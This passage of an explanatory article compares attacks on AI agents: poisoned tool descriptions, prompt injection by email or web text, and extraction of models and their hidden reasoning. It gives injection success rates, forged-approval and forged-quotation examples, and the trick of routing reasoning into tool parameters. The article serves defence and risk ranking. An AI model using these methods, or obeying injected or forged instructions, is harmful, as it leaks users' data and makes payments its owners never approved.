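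The exchange counts also include more than training data, so they don't measure how much of a student's ability came from the teacher. Most of Zhipu's traffic, for example, went to cleaning up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems.

### The three threats side by side

The table separates the tool layer from ordinary prompt injection because both attackers and defenders approach the two differently, even though a poisoned tool description is technically an injection.

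| | Tool layer | Ordinary prompt injection | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Runs or alters a server, or holds a stolen token | Writes an email, web page or other text that the agent reads | Queries the model as a customer |
| What the victim loses | Private data, credentials, control of the agent's actions | The same, within the agent's permissions | The model's abilities and hidden reasoning |
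| Who suffers | Users of the server and their employers | The agent's user, and people whose data it holds | Mainly the model's developer |
| Cost to the attacker | Low: publish a server and wait for users | Very low: send a message | High: millions of queries, thousands of accounts and a training run |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the server or revokes the token | Usually one session, longer if the agent stores the text | Permanent once the copy exists |
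| Detectability | Poor: the calls look valid | Poor: the calls look valid | Better: large, repetitive traffic, though spread over many accounts |
| Main defence | Review and pinning of definitions, narrow tokens, sandboxes | Resistant models, data policies, narrow permissions | Account checks, traffic analysis, hidden reasoning |

Google says that extraction does not typically endanger average users, because it does not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of an AI service. However, Anthropic's investigation found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. Some of these requests contained passwords and surveillance data. Extraction also harms the owners of stolen access keys. In the longer term, a copied model may spread dangerous abilities, since the safeguards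 that prevent Claude's misuse do not carry over to the copy, according to Anthropic.

### Where the threats meet

In an attack on an agent, injected text supplies the instruction and the agent's permissions set the damage. The expected loss is roughly:

```
expected loss = number of targets × success rate × loss per success
```

Suppose an attacker targets 100 companies whose agents can each pay an invoice of up to €5,000 without approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured their success rates on a simpler task, sending an email, but the rates can serve as an illustration:

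| Attack | Success rate | Payment limit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 0.67% | €5,000 | €3,350 |
| Rewritten text | 96.7% | €5,000 | €483,500 |
| Rewritten text | 96.7% | €50 | €4,835 |

The attacker increases the loss about 144-fold by rewriting the email. The companies reduce it by a factor of 100 when they lower the payment limit, and no wording of the email can raise that limit if the payment system enforces it. However, people now have to confirm every invoice above €50.

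Injection and extraction are less closely related, but stolen access keys could link them. Resellers that serve the copying companies use stolen keys, and agents' configuration files often contain access keys. A poisoned tool could therefore steal keys for use in a distillation campaign, although none of the companies has reported this happening.

Tool calls can also expose a model's hidden reasoning. Someone trying to copy the model can define a tool with a free-text parameter and get the model to write its reasoning there. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now scans the arguments of tool calls for leaked reasoning before returning them. OpenAI's interface also drops hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that tried to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

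Anthropic similarly stops new customers of its programming interface from changing the system prompt, messages or tools that came before Claude's reasoning. This resembles pinning, but it protects the model's developer from the customer. However, O'Shei points out that users need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent goes astray, so hiding it from people trying to copy the model can also hide the first signs of a successful injection.

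### A threat model's scores

Huang and colleagues tried to rank the threats to MCP with DREAD, a method from Microsoft that adds up five ratings of up to 10 points each. *Discoverability* here means how easily an attacker can find the weakness. These are five of the paper's 57 threats:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
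| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 |
| Model theft | 9 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| Advanced tool poisoning | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Over-broad permissions | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

The method labels a total of 40 or more as critical, 25 to 39 as high and 11 to 24 as medium. Tool poisoning has two entries. The entry for malicious changes to a tool's metadata or function ranks above model theft, while the entry for subtler manipulation of how the model understands a tool ranks below it.

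The ratings are judgements, and changing a single one can move a threat to another category. Huang and colleagues assume that model theft affects all users. If Google is right that it typically doesn't endanger them, the rating could be 0:

```
Model theft, as published:           9 + 5 + 9 + 10 + 0  =  33  (high)
Model theft, no users affected:      9 + 5 + 9 +  0 + 0  =  23  (medium)
```

Model theft would then score only 1.5 points above advanced tool poisoning. If advanced tool poisoning also got 8 points for discoverability, the rating for a publicly known threat, its total would rise to 29.5 and it would rank above model theft. That change would be reasonable, since researchers have published programs that write such descriptions.

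Adding up separate scores also hides how the threats combine. Prompt injection gets the maximum damage score and over-broad permissions get only 5, but an injected instruction can destroy a system only if the agent's permissions allow it. Someone who fixed the problems in order of score would leave permissions until near the end, even though tightening them would limit the harm from prompt injection, the top-ranked threat.

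### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate top-ten lists for language models, agents and MCP. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 list for language models. Model theft was tenth in the first edition of that list, but the 2025 edition includes it in the tenth category, excessive use of a model's resources, rather than listing it separately.

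The list for agents starts with attacks that change an agent's goal, which include prompt injection. Tool misuse comes second, and abuse of identities and privileges third. In the MCP list, exposed tokens and secrets come first, excessive permissions second and tool poisoning third.

Of the ten MCP categories, only tool poisoning and prompt injection through other content clearly involve text the agent reads. Most of the rest concern credentials, permissions, software packages, unsafe commands, missing logins, poor logging and unapproved servers. The tenth, about context that reaches the wrong users or agents, is borderline. Making a model perfectly resistant to malicious text would therefore not address most of the list. Recorded attacks on MCP software likewise mostly used malicious code or exploited faulty logins.

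These lists rank risks by expert opinion about what deserves attention, not by how often attacks happen. Each list also covers a different system, so prompt injection can be the main risk for language models in general while exposed tokens are the main risk for MCP.

### Can an agent ever be immune?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has argued that current models cannot fully separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even perfect separation would not be enough, because an attacker can mislead an agent with a false statement of fact.

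In their example, an employee's email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Suppose the agent has no way to check. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have made it up, and the email reads the same in both cases. The agent therefore pays with the same probability, *p*, in both:

```
Approval is real:     the agent wrongly refuses with probability   1 − p
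Approval is forged:   the agent wrongly pays with probability      p
Sum of both errors:   (1 − p) + p = 1
```

An agent that pays only 5% of forged requests will refuse 95% of real ones. More training can change *p*, but it can't reduce the sum of the two error rates, because nothing in the email distinguishes forged requests from real ones. The agent needs evidence from outside the email. If it can look up the approval in the company's records, it can tell the two cases apart, and both error rates can fall close to zero.

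The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where a real and a forged request look identical after every available check, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not show that such a pair always exists. They predict, plausibly, that the problem will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

The paper's most successful attack forged a quotation from the user and worked 96.7% of the time. Such a quotation can often be checked against the host's record of what the user told the agent or the mailbox's copy of what the user sent. The high success rate may therefore reflect the assistant's lack of these checks more than a limit that no design could overcome.

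If the argument is right, training models to resist injection remains useful against attacks that contain recognisable signs, but further training will help less and less against convincing lies. It would then do more good to verify the claims an agent relies on, such as who sent a message or whether someone approved a payment. It would also do more good to set hard limits on actions that are difficult or impossible to undo, where a company can accept that the agent will sometimes stop and ask.

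Pinning tool descriptions and comparing them with the code can expose some false ones. But a customer can't inspect a remote service to check a claim like the one in Microsoft's scenario, where, according to the tool description, the service needs a summary of unpaid invoices to detect fraud. The safest response is a permission rule that stops the agent from sending out the invoices, whether or not the claim is true.
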